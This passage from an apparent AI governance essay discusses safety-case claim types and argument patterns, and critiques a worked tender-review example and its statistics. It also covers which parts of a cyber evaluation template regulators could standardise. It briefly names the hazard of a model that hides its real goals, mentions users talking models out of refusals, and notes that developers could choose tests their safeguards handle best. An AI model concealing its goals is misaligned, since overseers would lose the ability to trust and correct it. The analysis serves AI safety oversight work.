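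The library has three main types of claim. The table divides two of them further.

| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Assertion: absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved offices |
| Assertion: marginal | The system is at least as safe as the version it replaces |
| Constrained | The system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources |
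| Capability-limited: by outside controls | The system cannot connect to outside databases |
| Capability-limited: by the model itself | The system cannot start a task unless a person tells it to |

The library's last type, limits within the model, covers two different situations. A model may be unable to write a working cyberattack, or it may be able to write one but be trained to refuse. Goemans and colleagues separate these because a user may be able to talk a model out of refusing but can't as easily give it an ability it lacks. If a regulator adopted this type, a developer could put a capable model that is trained to refuse in the same category as a model that lacks the ability.

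The types of argument deliberately overlap. A developer can argue that several layers of safeguards together meet the acceptance criteria (a demonstrative argument), argue that the system is no worse than a baseline (comparative), or explain an earlier failure and why it won't happen again (causal). Other types rely on estimates of risk, limits on capability, or recognised standards. In one example, the developer argues that its system follows the company's safety framework and that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risk. The logic is valid, but accepting the second premise means assuming most of what the developer has to prove.

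The library combines these types into four patterns. One is for systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong, and Lee and colleagues apply it to government tenders. Two officials normally score each bid. In the pilot, an AI system replaced one of them. The safety case can be summarised like this:

The claim is that review by a person and an AI system is at least as safe, fair and reliable as review by two people. The comparative argument is that a person and the AI system are no less consistent than two people. The evidence is a test on 200 artificial tenders, in which the inconsistency rate was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two people. The risk-based argument is that the remaining risk of inconsistency is below the 5% limit.

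The pattern makes the argument's weaknesses easy to see. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is much smaller than the margin of error, which is more than 2 points for a rate near 3% in 200 tenders if each tender counts once. The claim also covers fairness, but two reviewers can agree with each other and both be unfair to small companies.

Lee and colleagues also misapply the 5% limit. The pattern calls for a limit on how much worse the new system may be than the old one, but their worked case compares the limit with the AI pairing's own rate of 2.8%. A pairing with a rate of 4.9% would meet that limit, although it would be over 60% more inconsistent than two people. The comparative argument would catch this, but a developer that used only the risk-based argument could miss it. Lee and colleagues wrote the pattern themselves, so less experienced users will probably make similar mistakes.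 The mistake might have been harder to find in a long free-form report, though.

### The parts of safety practice that AI templates leave out

Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases has taken the name from older industries but left out much of the practice. They mainly object that developers build a model first and then look for reasons to release it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case should likewise begin early in development and continue until the system is retired.

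They want AI developers to keep hazard logs and to follow the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. The cyber template covers whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but not whether the developer could easily have reduced it. In the first set of scores, non-experts using the model find 14 flaws, which is below the threshold. If the developer could have cut that to 9 by removing some hacking material from the training data, the British principle would normally require it to do so.

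These criticisms apply more strongly to the template as a complete safety case than as part of one. Goemans and colleagues limited the template to decisions about release and said that earlier decisions matter too. The UK AI Security Institute added that a full safety case would also cover staff training and the company's safety culture. But a regulator that published only the cyber template would encourage developers to concentrate on the part of the safety case that the template covers.

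Feakins and colleagues also object to turning AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case has to change with its system and setting. Wassyng and colleagues, by contrast, want argument templates to serve as standards for medical devices. Feakins and colleagues do support industry standards for the security levels that AI developers already set for themselves, similar to the integrity levels used for cars. These standards would specify how much protection a given danger requires, but developers would still write their own safety arguments.

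The paper's example is easy to reuse. It covers two hazards, a model that hides its real goals and a model that helps people make weapons. The developer explains how it controls each hazard during development, at release and afterwards, and attaches evidence for each stage. A regulator could turn these stages into required headings without writing any of the argument. The example uses evidence from published research, not from one company's model, so it doesn't show how well the headings would work in practice.

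### Which parts are stable enough to standardise

The cyber template's questions have aged much better than the answers Goemans and colleagues suggested. A regulator still needs to know who might misuse the model, what tasks stand in for the attack, and how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities. The table gives a judgement on each part.

| Part of the template | How well it has aged | What a regulator could publish |
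|---|---|---|
| Attacker, method and target | The questions still apply, but agents may now act without an attacker | Required headings, with one for the model acting alone |
| Human baseline | Still useful if people work without AI | A data form for who took part, what help they had and how long they spent |
| Choice of tasks | Individual tasks become too easy, but biased selection remains a risk | Acceptance criteria for who chooses tasks and when |
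| Elicitation methods | They change as researchers find better ones | A heading for methods, with no fixed list |
| Completeness claims | The claim about low scores looks weaker after the break-in | Prompts asking what each list might leave out |
| Conclusion that the model is too weak | False for leading models | An optional pattern with a rule for when to stop using it |

The human baseline is probably the best place to start. It takes only a few lines to record, it would have prevented the confusion over whether apprentices could use AI, and it doesn't commit the regulator to any theory of why a model is safe. The EU's AI Office could ask for it in the Model Report.

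Acceptance criteria for choosing tasks would take more work than a prewritten inability argument, because the regulator would need outsiders who could select good tasks and keep them secret from developers. But the criteria would be more useful, because they would still be needed if a developer switched to a control argument. The developer would then have to choose tasks for testing its safeguards, and could choose the ones its safeguards handle best.
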